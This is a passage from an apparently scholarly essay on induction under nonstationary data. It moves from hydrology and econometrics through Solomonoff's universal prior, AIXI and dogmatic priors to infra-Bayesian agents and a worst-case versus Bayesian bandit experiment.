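Milly, Betancourt and colleagues accept much of this in their reply, *On Critiques of “Stationarity is Dead”* (2015). They agree that if long memory is possible, it is extremely hard to reject stationarity from observations alone, and they never proposed doing so. They expect change because of thermodynamics. Warmer air can hold more water vapour, and warming changes evaporation, how much water snow stores, and how hard it rains. These effects will grow over the decades a dam is designed to last, even if nobody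 can yet distinguish them from natural variation.

They also stress the error of missing a real trend. Suppose the average flow of the river with H = 0.8 really fell by 10 per cent from the first half of a century to the second. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate would detect the fall only about 20 per cent of the time, even if the statistician knew H and the standard deviation exactly.

Koutsoyiannis and Montanari seem to go too far when they argue that a nonstationary process cannot be ergodic and that nobody can learn from data without ergodicity. Milly and colleagues describe models that add a changing mean to a stationary random part, and a statistician can learn about both parts if the form of the change is known. For example, if a coin's chance of heads drifts steadily, a statistician can fit a line to the tosses.

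The main disagreement is about how precisely a cause must be known. Koutsoyiannis and Montanari want a formula that has passed a test on new data. Milly and colleagues cannot offer one, because climate models disagree and there is no second Earth to experiment on. They treat the models' projections as samples of possible futures, with errors that planners must also estimate, and argue that ignoring the projections would be worse. They add that their critics' preferred response, assuming more uncertainty about the future than the past showed, already makes the probabilities depend on time. They do not claim to have found a replacement for stationarity.

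### What a physical cause adds

Physical knowledge can settle a question that the record leaves almost open. Suppose the river's average either stayed the same or fell by 10 per cent halfway through the century, and the observed drop is exactly 10 per cent. If the years are independent, the record is about 23 times as probable under a real fall as under a constant average. With H = 0.8, it is only 1.9 times as probable. Two people whose knowledge of the river led them to give a real fall probabilities of 10 and 90 per cent before seeing the record should then raise them to 17 and 94 per cent respectively.

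Knowing why the flow fell also helps to predict it. If it fell because farmers upstream built a canal, it will stay low for as long as they use the canal. If it fell because a long-memory process wandered downwards, it will probably drift back towards its average, though perhaps not for centuries. Norton thinks every induction needs local facts like these. An agent whose only evidence is the series of levels lacks them, whereas people learned them from other rivers, from laboratory physics or from watching the canal being dug.

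### Permanent and fading shocks in economics

Economists face the same problem when they ask whether a shock has a permanent effect. Suppose a sudden rise in oil prices raises inflation by 1 percentage point. If 98 per cent of the effect survives from each quarter to the next, only 0.13 points are left after 25 years. If all of it survives, inflation is still 1 point higher. The two shares are hard to tell apart in a record of 272 quarters because the usual method underestimates them, and its estimate averages about 98 per cent when the true share is 100 per cent.

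A longer record could distinguish these two cases, but for any finite record, some rates of fading are too slow to distinguish from no fading at all. For example, if 99.99 per cent of a shock survives each quarter, 97 per cent remains after 272 quarters, and an economist would need thousands of quarters to notice the decline.

Müller and Watson (2015), in *Low-Frequency Econometrics*, measure how much evidence a record contains about long cycles. They describe the slow movements of a series by fitting cosine waves. In a record of T years, the waves have periods of 2T, 2T/2, 2T/3 and so on. A 65-year record has roughly 2 × 65/11, or 12, waves with periods longer than about 11 years. They use 12 waves for American inflation and growth from 1947 to 2014, reducing 272 quarterly values to 12 numbers plus the average.

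Twelve numbers leave a lot of uncertainty about how long shocks last. Müller and Watson measure persistence by a number d. A shock fades quickly if d is 0, fades slowly if d is between 0 and 1, and has a permanent effect if d is 1. For a stationary series with long memory, d is H − ½, so the estimate for the Nile was 0.39. For inflation, their 90 per cent confidence interval for d runs from 0.32 to 1.21, which allows both permanent shocks and a stationary process like the one fitted to the Nile. For growth in output per person, the interval runs from −0.49 to 0.44. This rules out permanent effects on the growth rate at that confidence level but allows both long memory and no memory.

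Müller and Watson point out in a later handbook chapter, *Low-Frequency Analysis of Economic Time Series* (drafted in 2019, revised in 2024), that 71 years of data contain only seven decades and fewer than three separate periods of 25 years. An economist can get more precise answers by fitting a model to quarterly movements and using it to infer long-run behaviour, but those answers may be badly wrong if quarterly and long-run movements have different causes. Müller and Watson therefore discard the quarterly movements and accept wider intervals. Measuring inflation daily over the same years would not narrow those intervals, because the record would still contain only about twelve waves longer than 11 years.

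## The universal prior: one distribution over every computable environment

An economist's conclusions about inflation, or a hydrologist's about the Nile, depend partly on assumptions that the record can't supply. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a single prior that would supply them in every case. Its hypotheses are all the environments that a computer program could simulate, including those that involve chance, and it gives more weight to environments with shorter programs. The agent then updates by Bayes' rule. It doesn't assume that its data are i.i.d., that its environment is stationary, or that any event will recur.

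### Description length

The *description length* of a sequence, also called its Kolmogorov complexity and written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. The first 1,023 tosses of the coin whose runs double in length take 1,023 bits to list one by one, but a program that alternates heads and tails in ten runs, each twice as long as the last, takes only a few dozen characters. Most sequences have no such short program. There are fewer than 2³⁰⁰ programs shorter than 300 bits, so fewer than one in 2⁷²³ of all sequences of 1,023 tosses has a description that short.

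An environment that involves chance also has a description length K, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes its probabilities. Solomonoff's prior gives the environment a weight of 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves the weight. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* describes another way to define the same prior, up to a constant factor. A sequence's probability is the chance that a program's output begins with that sequence when fair coin tosses determine the program's bits. Any particular program of K bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so sequences with short programs are the most likely to appear.

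Suppose there are only three candidates for the doubling coin: the tosses are fair and independent (20 bits), each toss differs from the previous one with a fixed but unknown probability (40 bits), or the runs double in length (100 bits). These description lengths are made up, but the arithmetic is the same for any others. If an environment of length K gives the record a probability of 2⁻ᵇ, its weight after the record is proportional to 2^−(K + b). The table shows K + b for each candidate, and the one with the lowest total is the most probable.

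| Tosses so far | Fair and independent | Fixed chance of a change | Doubling runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 | 51 | 61 | 100 |
| 63 | 83 | 70 | 100 |
| 127 | 147 | 80 | 100 |
| 255 | 275 | 92 | 100 |
| 511 | 531 | 107 | 100 |
| 1,023 | 1,043 | 122 | 100 |

After 511 tosses, the doubling rule is about 95 times as probable as its nearest rival. The agent therefore assigns probability 0.99 to the change at toss 512, the first change it anticipates.

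### A limit on the total error

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this kind of forecaster makes only a limited amount of error over an infinite future. Let the error at each toss be the difference between the agent's probability of heads and the true probability, given the tosses so far. If the true environment is computable and has a description length of K bits, the expected sum of all the squared errors is at most

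(ln 2 / 2) × K,

or about 0.35 per bit. For a 1,000-bit environment, the limit is about 347. (*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* states the bound up to an additive constant.)

The agent's distribution M is a weighted sum that includes the true distribution μ with weight 2⁻ᴷ, so M(x) ≥ 2⁻ᴷμ(x) for every sequence x. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* calls this inequality the central ingredient of the proof. It implies that the logarithm of μ(x)/M(x) is at most K ln 2. This logarithm is a sum with one term per toss, and the expected value of each term is at least twice the expected squared error at that toss. The expected squared errors therefore add up to at most half of K ln 2.

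With a limit of 347, the agent can expect to be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most 34,700 tosses. If the environment is deterministic and has a 1,000-bit description, the agent gives the correct outcome a probability of 1/2 or less at most 1,000 times, because each such toss at least halves the probability that M gives to the record, which never falls below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰.

The theorem doesn't specify when the errors will happen. An environment can produce a long, simple sequence and then become complicated, and the bits that describe the later part count towards K from the start. *A Philosophical Treatise* gives a bound on future errors that depends mainly on how many bits it takes to describe the environment given the record so far. The record barely lowers this bound if the future is nothing like the past, but an agent that sees the same million-bit picture every day needs almost no further bits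 after the first day.

After n heads in a row, the agent gives tails a probability of roughly 2^−K(n), where K(n) is the length of the shortest description of n. Oddly, this makes tails more probable after 1,000,000 heads than after 982,093, because 1,000,000 has a shorter description. *A Philosophical Treatise* defends this by arguing that numbers with short descriptions occur more often in the world. An agent that had lost count would also average over the possible values of n, which would smooth out the peaks in probability at simple numbers.

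Solomonoff's forecaster can predict well even when the true environment isn't computable. If a coin's bias is a number whose digits no program can produce, Laplace's rule still forecasts the tosses well. That rule is a short program, so by the same inequality Solomonoff's forecaster does almost as well.

### When opinions merge

Solomonoff's bound concerns the next toss, while Blackwell and Dubins's 1962 convergence theorem for realizable problems covers the whole future. It applies if an agent gives positive probability to every event that has positive probability in the true environment, including events that depend on infinitely many tosses. Then, with probability 1, the largest difference between the agent's probability and the true one, over all future events, shrinks to zero as the record grows. Statisticians call this *merging of opinions*. Two agents with different priors will also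 come to agree if both meet the condition.

Laplace's rule shows why the condition matters. If a coin always lands heads, the rule's probability of heads on the next toss reaches 0.999 after 1,000 tosses. At that point, the rule still puts the chance that the first million tosses all land heads at only 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.001. The probability of heads forever stays at 0 however long the run of heads, because the rule's uniform prior gives probability 0 to a bias of exactly 1. An agent using this rule therefore gets better at forecasting the next toss, but its beliefs about the whole future never approach the truth.

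"Always heads" is a very short program, so Solomonoff's prior gives it a positive weight, which is enough for merging. If every toss lands heads, the agent's probability that all future tosses will too approaches 1. *A Philosophical Treatise* makes this argument about black ravens and emphasizes that it doesn't assume that observations are i.i.d. or stationary.

The Bayesian who judges the doubling coin's tosses exchangeable doesn't meet the condition and never recovers. The universal prior protects an agent against that kind of mistake by making the learning problem realizable for every computable environment. But the agent still has to be certain that its environment is computable, or at least that some computable rule forecasts it well.

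### From forecasting to acting

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended the proposal in 2000 to agents that choose actions and receive rewards. He called the resulting agent *AIXI*. Let V(π, ν) be the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν. AIXI follows the policy that maximizes

Σ 2^−K(ν) × V(π, ν),

where the sum runs over all computable environments.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* treats the agent's entire history as its current state, so no state occurs twice. For a realistic case, it suggests a lifetime of about 2³² steps and about 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible combinations of action and observation. Like an agent in a general environment, such an agent can't try everything and will almost never meet the same situation again.

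AIXI's forecasts of its observations converge to the truth, as a passive forecaster's do. But no similar bound limits how much reward it loses, because a single action can permanently put high reward out of reach. AIXI also learns to predict only the results of the actions it takes, so its beliefs about other actions can stay as they were in the prior.

### A prior under which the agent never explores

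Description length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the *universal machine* that runs the programs. A sequence that needs a long program on one machine may need only a short one on another. For any two machines, the difference in program length is at most the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A forecaster can tolerate this because it adds at most a fixed number of bits to K, and so at most a fixed amount to the total error.

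An acting agent may not be able to tolerate it, as *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows with a *dogmatic prior*. The construction starts with any computable policy π, such as always drinking coffee, and any small number ε. It uses an environment that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal prior predicts for as long as the agent follows π, but gives zero reward forever once the agent does anything else. The dogmatic prior gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and multiplies all the original weights by ε/2. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so the prior is universal.

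Suppose ε is 0.01 and the agent expects a reward of 0.3 a day from following π, out of a possible 1. The threatening environment has about 99 per cent of the total weight, so doing anything else is worth less than 0.01 a day, even if the agent would get the maximum reward forever in every other environment. The agent therefore keeps following π. Nothing it sees can reduce the threatening environment's weight, because both parts of the prior make identical predictions while the agent follows π. For a forecaster, the same change of prior carries a penalty of at most eight bits, which adds less than 3 to the limit on total squared error.

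In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent gets a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. The agent follows π and scores 1/3, though it could score 1/2 by guessing at random. The threat fails only if the agent considers just its next reward, or expects almost no reward from π and so has little to lose.

The common reply that the choice of machine matters only while the record is short is a good one for forecasters, but it doesn't remove the threat. The threat remains even if the agent starts its record with all existing scientific knowledge, as *A Philosophical Treatise* says it can. The threatening environment predicts the contents of every textbook exactly as well as the ordinary prior does, and differs only in what happens if this particular agent disobeys.

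One could also reject such priors as contrived, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind them are unnatural, but a natural machine is hard to define. One could require that the machine and some reference machine each be able to imitate the other with a short program, but one would still have to choose the reference machine. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they imitate one another. He looked for a set of weights that such imitation would leave unchanged, and proved that none exists.

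Hutter had earlier proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the class includes all computable environments, because for any policy there is an environment that rewards its choices and punishes all others. They also found that under a suitable universal prior, doing nothing is almost the best policy.

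Making the agent explore more than its prior recommends does help. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random and acts as if it were the real one. Leike and Hutter mention a similar remedy but warn that it requires actions the agent considers very likely to be harmful or dangerous. The agent may therefore fall into a trap by exploring, though it may never learn if it only follows its prior.

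### What no program can compute

No program can compute the description length of every sequence. Finding the shortest program that prints a sequence requires ruling out every shorter one, and some of those run for so long that nobody can tell whether they will ever print anything. A computer can approximate Solomonoff's probabilities from below by adding the weight of each program once it has printed the sequence, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

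AIXI is harder still to compute. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that no program can even produce a series of guesses that always eventually settles on AIXI's choice. For any fixed margin, though, such a program exists for a policy whose expected reward is within that margin of AIXI's.

Defenders answer that the theory is a standard to aim at. Nobody can search every possible game of chess, but knowing what a complete search would do has helped people build strong chess programs. *A Philosophical Treatise* describes several approximations. One adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length, which makes the measure computable. Another, *context tree weighting*, considers only environments in which the next observation depends on a limited number of recent ones, and combines all these environments efficiently.

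These methods are useful, but they lack the original guarantee. An agent that looks back only ten tosses no longer has the true environment among its hypotheses. It can learn that the doubling coin tends to repeat itself, but not when a run of 256 will end.

### An agent inside its environment

AIXI is separate from its environment and exchanges only actions and observations with it. A real agent's body, memory and calculations are part of the world it tries to predict. Since no program can compute AIXI's choices, an environment that contained AIXI would generally not be computable either, and AIXI would give it no weight.

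A real agent has limited memory and speed. It might still be able to store a complete set of physical laws, because a short program can generate a large world. But to forecast the world exactly, it would have to run that program and finish before the events happened, and the simulation would include the agent running the program. In practice, the agent has to use simpler models that leave out most of the world, including most of itself, so none of them is the true environment.

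The same problem arises between agents. If two AIXI agents play a game, neither is among the hypotheses the other considers. In game theory, an agent's prior contains a *grain of truth* if it gives the other players' actual policies a positive probability. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* constructs a large class of environments that contains the agents reasoning about it. The construction uses a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that may consult the same device. Agents that use Thompson sampling over this class eventually play so that none could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy.

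This shows that agents can reason about one another without contradiction. A computer could only approximate the device by revising its answers indefinitely, so the result doesn't establish that a limited agent can reason this way.

### Certain to succeed

A theorem of Joseph Doob and Paul Lévy shows that every standard Bayesian agent is certain in advance that its opinion on any given question about the data will converge to the truth. The philosopher Gordon Belot argues in *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013) that this makes "a certain sort of arrogance" a requirement of rationality. He describes his argument as related to, but sharper than, one that the statistician Philip Dawid made in 1982.

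His argument uses a topological definition of a typical sequence, which a game can illustrate. Two players build an infinite sequence of heads and tails by taking turns to add as many tosses as they like. A set of sequences is *meagre*, or negligibly small, if the second player can always keep the result outside it. A property is typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set. The second player can stop the share of heads from converging to 1/2 by alternately adding enough heads to push it above two thirds and enough tails to push it below one third. The sequences whose share does converge to 1/2 are therefore meagre, although a fair coin produces one with probability 1. By this definition, the doubling coin is more typical than the fair one.

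Suppose an agent wonders whether a coin will eventually land tails every time. Belot calls the agent open-minded about this hypothesis if, whatever it has seen, some further tosses would raise the probability it assigns to the hypothesis to at least 1/2 and others would lower it below 1/2. The second player can alternate between the two kinds of continuation, so the agent's opinion never settles on the truth. An open-minded agent therefore fails to converge to the truth on a typical sequence, even though it is certain that it will converge.

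Philosophers have offered several replies:

- Adam Elga, in *Bayesian Humility* (2016), points out that the theorem depends on Kolmogorov's axiom of continuity. A Bayesian who drops the axiom can doubt that its opinions will converge. But Gong and colleagues show in *Deceptive Credences* (2020) that the modest beliefs Elga proposed can converge to certainty in something false.
- Simon Huttegger would have agents ignore any distinction between events that only infinitely many observations could reveal.
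- Brian Skyrms had argued in 1984 that it makes no sense to ask an agent why the truth shouldn't be among the sequences on which it fails, because the agent's own probabilities already answer that question.

Zaffora Blando, in *Pride and Probability*, finds that success is typical for several classes of question that are close enough to being settled by finitely many observations. Whether a coin will ever land tails is an easy case, because a single tail settles it and the agent can fail on at most one sequence. But every sufficiently complex class contains questions on which failure is typical.

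I doubt that topological typicality is a good guide to what an agent should expect, since by that standard we should also expect the share of heads in a fair coin's tosses never to settle. Every computable sequence has a positive probability under the universal prior, and the sequences on which the agent fails have a total probability of zero, so the agent never fails on a computable sequence. In a computable environment that involves chance, it fails with probability zero. The agent is therefore immodest only in being certain that its environment is computable.

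### What the prior still has to decide

Solomonoff's forecaster doesn't need i.i.d. data, so in principle it removes one of the three obstacles for any agent in a computable environment. It doesn't solve the problem of slow change, because no prior can make the agent's record of past observations more informative.

Suppose an agent considers only a steady fair coin and the coin whose chance of heads rises by one millionth per toss, and that the drifting coin takes 20 more bits to describe. The agent begins with odds of about a million to one in favour of the steady coin. If the coin is drifting, 10,000 tosses provide only about one bit of evidence for the drift. The odds against drift are still about 500,000 to one, so the agent's long-range forecasts are almost the same as if it had ruled drift out. It needs about 27,500 tosses before it can expect the evidence to outweigh the 20 bits. On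 a machine with a built-in instruction for drift, both descriptions might be equally long, and the same 10,000 tosses would give odds of about two to one in favour of drift. The error bound holds on both machines, but the long-range forecast depends on which one the agent uses.

The prior also has to replace the controlled experiments that an agent can't run. The coffee drinker needed a limit on how long coffee's effects could be delayed. Under the universal prior, she doesn't have to choose one, because a rule with an extra effect after 400 days generally takes a few more bits to describe and so gets less weight. But she can't use a year's diary to check whether that weight is right. Even an endless diary may contain no evidence about the effects of an action she never takes.

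## A questioner who anticipates the answers: sets of probabilities and regret

A prior that a real computer can use leaves out every environment too complicated for that computer to simulate, including any that contains someone who can predict the agent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates the danger with a bet. In each round, a very good predictor called Omega has two yes-no questions and asks one of them. The agent, Bob, believes each answer is equally likely to be yes or no, independently of the other. He can bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. He wins 1.1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong.

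Bob assumes that Omega's choice of question does not depend on his answers, so he expects to gain 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 a round. But Omega knows the true answers, predicts Bob's, and asks a question he will get wrong whenever there is one. Suppose Bob would answer yes to both questions.

| True answers | Question Omega asks | Bob's result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | Either | +1.1 |
| Yes, no | The second | −1 |
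| No, yes | The first | −1 |
| No, no | Either | −1 |

The four cases are equally likely, so Bob loses an average of 0.475 a round (1/4 × 1.1 − 3/4 × 1). The other three ways of answering do no better. Bob would also keep betting if he held a different single distribution over the true answers and Omega's choice. Once he hears the question, either yes or no has a probability of at least 1/2, so he still expects to gain at least 0.05.

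The bet resembles a Dutch book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* defines as a set of bets that guarantees one side a net loss. Bob's loss isn't guaranteed, because he wins a quarter of the rounds, but over 100 independent rounds his chance of avoiding a loss is below one in a million. The bookmaker in the usual argument needs to know only the agent's prices, whereas Omega also needs to know the true answers.

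### Planning for the worst question

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, agrees with Bob about the questions but makes no assumption about Omega. She uses a set of distributions. In all of them, the four pairs of true answers are equally likely, but Omega may choose the question by any rule. She judges each plan by its worst expected result over the set. For any fixed pair of answers she might give, the set contains a distribution like the one in the table, so she values betting at −0.475. She declines because declining is worth 0.

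She could do better with a coin that Omega can't predict. If she tossed it to choose between yes and no, she would be right half the time whichever question Omega asked, and would gain 0.05 a round under every distribution in her set. Kosoy and her co-author Alex Appel don't assume that an agent has such a coin. They treat the agent's source of random numbers as part of the environment, and allow that the source may be biased or that others may be able to inspect it. They presented infra-Bayesianism in 2020, as Vanessa and Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*.

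A Bayesian can reply that Bob's prior is too narrow. He will lose about 75 of the first 100 rounds, and even the first offer was a sign that Omega expected to profit. If his hypotheses included "Omega asks me whatever I am about to get wrong", he would soon believe it. He would then give himself a 1/4 chance of being right whichever answers he planned, and would decline the offer, as Ingrid does. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objects that Bob would have to give up the ordinary assumption that his answer doesn't influence the truth. This objection seems too strong, because Bob's habits can influence which question Omega asks without changing the correct answer to either question.

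More seriously, Bob has to think of Omega's habit in advance, and Omega might use a different one, such as asking easy questions until Bob raises his stakes. If Omega has a perfect model of Bob, Bob can't have a perfect model of Omega, since that model would contain a perfect model of himself. He can still learn simple facts about Omega, such as how often he loses, but he can't list everything Omega might do. Ingrid doesn't need a list, but with only this one set of distributions, she would also decline if a harmless questioner chose questions by tossing a coin, and would give up an expected 500 over 10,000 rounds.

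### Frequencies that never settle

Ingrid's set is a *credal set*, a set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Credal sets are usually convex, meaning they contain every mixture of their members. For a single event, a credal set gives an interval of probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.45.

Peter Walley, who wrote a standard work on such sets in 1991, interpreted them through bets. Suppose an agent's interval for heads runs from 1/3 to 2/3. The agent will pay up to £0.33 for a bet that pays £1 on heads, and will sell that bet for £0.67 or more. At prices in between, it does neither, so Walley's theory doesn't need the single price that the usual betting argument assumes. Heads and tails each have an upper probability of 2/3, but "heads or tails" has an upper probability of 1, so upper probabilities, unlike ordinary probabilities, don't have to add up.

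In *Strictly Frequentist Imprecise Probability*, Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson (2023) derive such sets from frequencies, much as Kosoy proposed to Taylor. If a relative frequency has no limit, they use the set of its *cluster points*, the values that it keeps coming arbitrarily close to. For the coin whose runs double in length, the share of heads keeps moving back and forth between one third and two thirds. Each toss can move the share less than the previous toss could, so the share keeps coming arbitrarily close to every value in between, and the cluster points fill the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. If a frequency does converge, its only cluster point is the limit.

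They also prove a converse. Given a suitable set of probabilities for a finite number of outcomes, they construct a sequence whose frequencies have exactly that set of cluster points. For example, to get the interval from 0.3 to 0.45, one can write heads until the share of heads reaches 0.45, then tails until it falls to 0.3, and repeat.

Fröhlich and colleagues argue that no finite record could refute the claim that real frequencies always settle eventually, so the claim is an idealization rather than a finding. They think it suits records that look stable but not those that keep fluctuating, and they cite measurements in which frequencies were still unstable after very long observation. The interval is also an idealization, because a finite record has no cluster points.

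The interval also leaves out the order of the tosses. Someone who knows only that the share of heads stays between 1/3 and 2/3 has no reason to expect the doubling coin to repeat its last outcome. *Data Models With Two Manifestations of Imprecision* (Fröhlich and Williamson, 2024) therefore distinguishes unstable overall frequencies from stable ones that hide differences between subsequences. If a coin's bias alternates between 0.3 and 0.7, the share of heads converges to 0.5 overall, but to 0.3 on odd-numbered tosses and 0.7 on even-numbered ones.

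Fröhlich and Williamson also separate two reasons for using a set of probabilities. An agent may believe that there is one true probability but not know it, in which case learning it would remove the need for the set. Or the data may come from many different probabilities, so that no single probability would describe the data even if the agent knew everything about how they arose. They think imprecise beliefs are warranted at least in the second case. They don't settle the first, which Bayesians dispute most.

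### Hypotheses that leave most of the world open

Kosoy and Appel use credal sets as the hypotheses of a learning agent. An agent can't hope to learn the exact state of a world more complicated than itself, so they want it to learn and use some of the world's properties.

In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Kosoy gave the example of an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. The hypothesis "every second bit is 0" is the set of all distributions that give this pattern probability 1. The remaining bits can follow any rule, including one that no program can compute. Filan asked why the agent couldn't average over the set. Kosoy replied that an average is a single distribution, which gives definite probabilities for the remaining bits too. The agent has to compute those probabilities, so it would in effect be certain that the remaining bits are simple.

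A Bayesian with false beliefs about the remaining bits might still learn the pattern. Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that a version of Solomonoff's forecaster learns the pattern when every second bit is 0, whatever the others are. They left open what happens if each of those bits is 0 with a fixed probability, such as 80 per cent. Solomonoff's forecaster isn't computable, so the result doesn't cover the priors that real agents use.

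An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over sets. If ζ(Θ) is the prior probability of the set Θ, the agent chooses the policy π that maximizes

Σ ζ(Θ) × (the lowest expected reward of π over all environments in Θ).

An infra-Bayesian agent averages over hypotheses as a Bayesian does, and takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel imagine an opponent called Murphy, who knows the agent's policy and picks the worst environment that the hypothesis allows.

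The main guarantee is a lower bound on the agent's reward. Suppose the true environment belongs to one of the agent's sets, and let v be the highest average reward that a single policy can guarantee in every environment in that set. For suitable classes of hypotheses, the agent's expected average reward is at least v minus an amount that shrinks to zero as the agent becomes more patient. The agent needs only a hypothesis that correctly describes part of the true environment. Kosoy has proved that the guarantee is achievable for hypotheses with a finite number of hidden states, provided the agent can get from any state to any other whatever Murphy does. This condition excludes traps, as similar conditions do for ordinary agents.

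### Keeping a plan after new evidence

Agents that plan for the worst case can be tempted to abandon a good plan after learning something new. Diffractor and Vanessa illustrate this with a fair coin. The agent sees how the coin lands and then says "heads" or "tails". It knows it is in one of two environments but assigns them no probabilities. In the first, it gets a reward of 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In the second, it gets 0.5 if the coin lands tails, whatever it says. If the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

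Before the toss, the best plan is to say "tails" whatever happens. Its expected reward is 0.5 in the first environment and 0.75 in the second, so its worst case is 0.5. Naming the side that came up would give 1 in the first environment but only 0.25 in the second.

Now suppose the coin lands heads. If the agent updates each distribution separately and forgets about the other outcome, saying "heads" gets 1 or 0 and saying "tails" gets 0 or 1. Both answers have a worst case of 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan.

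The remedy is to attach two numbers to each distribution. The scale λ is the probability the distribution gave to what has happened, and the offset b is the expected reward from what could have happened but didn't. The agent then values an action at λ × (its expected reward now) + b. Here λ is 0.5 in both environments, and b is 0.5 in the first and 0.25 in the second. Saying "heads" is therefore worth 1 in the first environment and 0.25 in the second, while saying "tails" is worth 0.5 and 0.75. The worst cases are again 0.25 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the agent sticks to its plan.

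### How weak the guarantee is

A lower bound allows foolish behaviour whenever the world turns out better than the bound requires. Suppose the agent always loses 1 more by taking action Y than by taking action X, and loses a further 10 each time it observes a 1. The agent's actions don't affect the observations. Each of its hypotheses gives an interval for the chance of a 1 after each action, but specifies no pattern over time. Consider a policy that takes Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to X once that pattern breaks.

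This policy meets the guarantee. If Murphy's control over the observations is limited, the pattern soon breaks by chance and the agent loses little. If Murphy can produce any observations, the worst case is a 1 every time, and the agent loses 10 a round. Under the alternating pattern, the agent loses an average of 5 a round, plus 1 for taking Y, so Murphy would never choose it. But if the agent's real environment does alternate, the agent will needlessly lose 1 every round forever.

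Adding hypotheses about simple patterns removes this failure, and partial descriptions can remove others. Suppose the observation is 1 at every *square-free* number (a number that can't be divided by 4, 9 or any larger square) and 0 elsewhere. No hypothesis with a finite number of states describes this sequence exactly, but an infra-Bayesian agent may have the true hypothesis "every fourth and every ninth bit is 0". Under this hypothesis, Murphy can make two thirds of the bits 1, for a loss of 6.67 a round. If the agent took Y whenever it saw the square-free pattern, Murphy could produce that pattern instead. Only 61 per cent of the bits would then be 1, but the total loss would be 6.08 + 1 = 7.08 a round. The infra-Bayesian guarantee therefore rules out taking Y in response to the pattern, whereas the usual guarantee for Bayesian learners with finite-state hypotheses doesn't apply to this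 sequence.

This is an improvement, but the agent needs hypotheses that explain nearly all of its good luck. General hypotheses that limit how bad unexplained events can be, such as "no more than 65 ones in any 100 rounds", all eventually fail on a sequence whose runs keep doubling in length. Nobody has yet described a class of hypotheses that is rich enough for the real world and small enough for an agent to use.

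In response to a related criticism, Kosoy argues that some of the foolish behaviour may be unavoidable. An agent with a rich prior can never be certain that touching a hot stove has no hidden benefit, so it has to keep exploring to some extent. She also expects that an agent using natural learning methods would touch the stove only if doing so were a good choice under some plausible hypothesis, although the guarantee alone doesn't ensure this.

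### The cost of caution

Critics also worry that an agent that plans for the worst will be too cautious to do anything, since it might have a stroke at any moment. Defenders point out that the agent has a prior over hypotheses, some of which put a limit on the chance of a stroke. If one of these is true, the agent can learn it and plan accordingly, so it assumes the worst only about what it can't learn. A hypothesis on which the agent is doomed whatever it does also has no effect on its choices, because it lowers the value of every policy equally.

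The last point doesn't cover disasters that leave some actions worthwhile. If a meteor were about to strike, saying goodbye to one's family would still have value. An agent that puts "meteor" and "no meteor" into the same credal set may spend much of its life saying goodbye, but one that treats them as separate hypotheses and gives the meteor a very low probability won't. The agent's behavior therefore depends heavily on which uncertainties get probabilities, and its designer has to decide this in advance.

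*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple prototype to measure how much reward an agent gives up by being cautious. The agent chooses repeatedly between two arms, which give a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, it has nothing else to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is which, but assigns no probabilities to "safe" and "risky". The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always choose the arm with the higher expected reward.

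| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

Caution helps a great deal if the alternative is a badly wrong prior, but it greatly increases regret in a world that is nearly always safe. The median regret of 39.6 in the safe worlds equals the loss from choosing the worse arm 99 times.

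The Bayesian in the third row is a weak comparison because it underestimates the risk by a factor of 99. The reported regrets imply that, in the risky world, each pull of the dangerous arm has a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, for an average loss of 10 a pull. The better arm's advantage is only 0.4 a pull, so a Bayesian that gave the risky world a probability above about 4 per cent would also begin by avoiding that arm once it knew which one it was. The experiment shows that caution protects an agent against a severe mistake in its prior, but many ordinary priors would have protected it too.

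In another experiment, one arm's chance of giving a reward lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and the other's between 0.4 and 0.8, and both may change at every step for unknown reasons. The infra-Bayesian agent always takes the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of 0.4. It doesn't switch even if the first arm keeps giving more rewards, because an opponent could be luring it. Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the allowed values would also start with the second arm. They have so far tested only small problems in which actions have no lasting effects, and say that their bounds on regret still grow in proportion to time.

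### Following advice without probabilities

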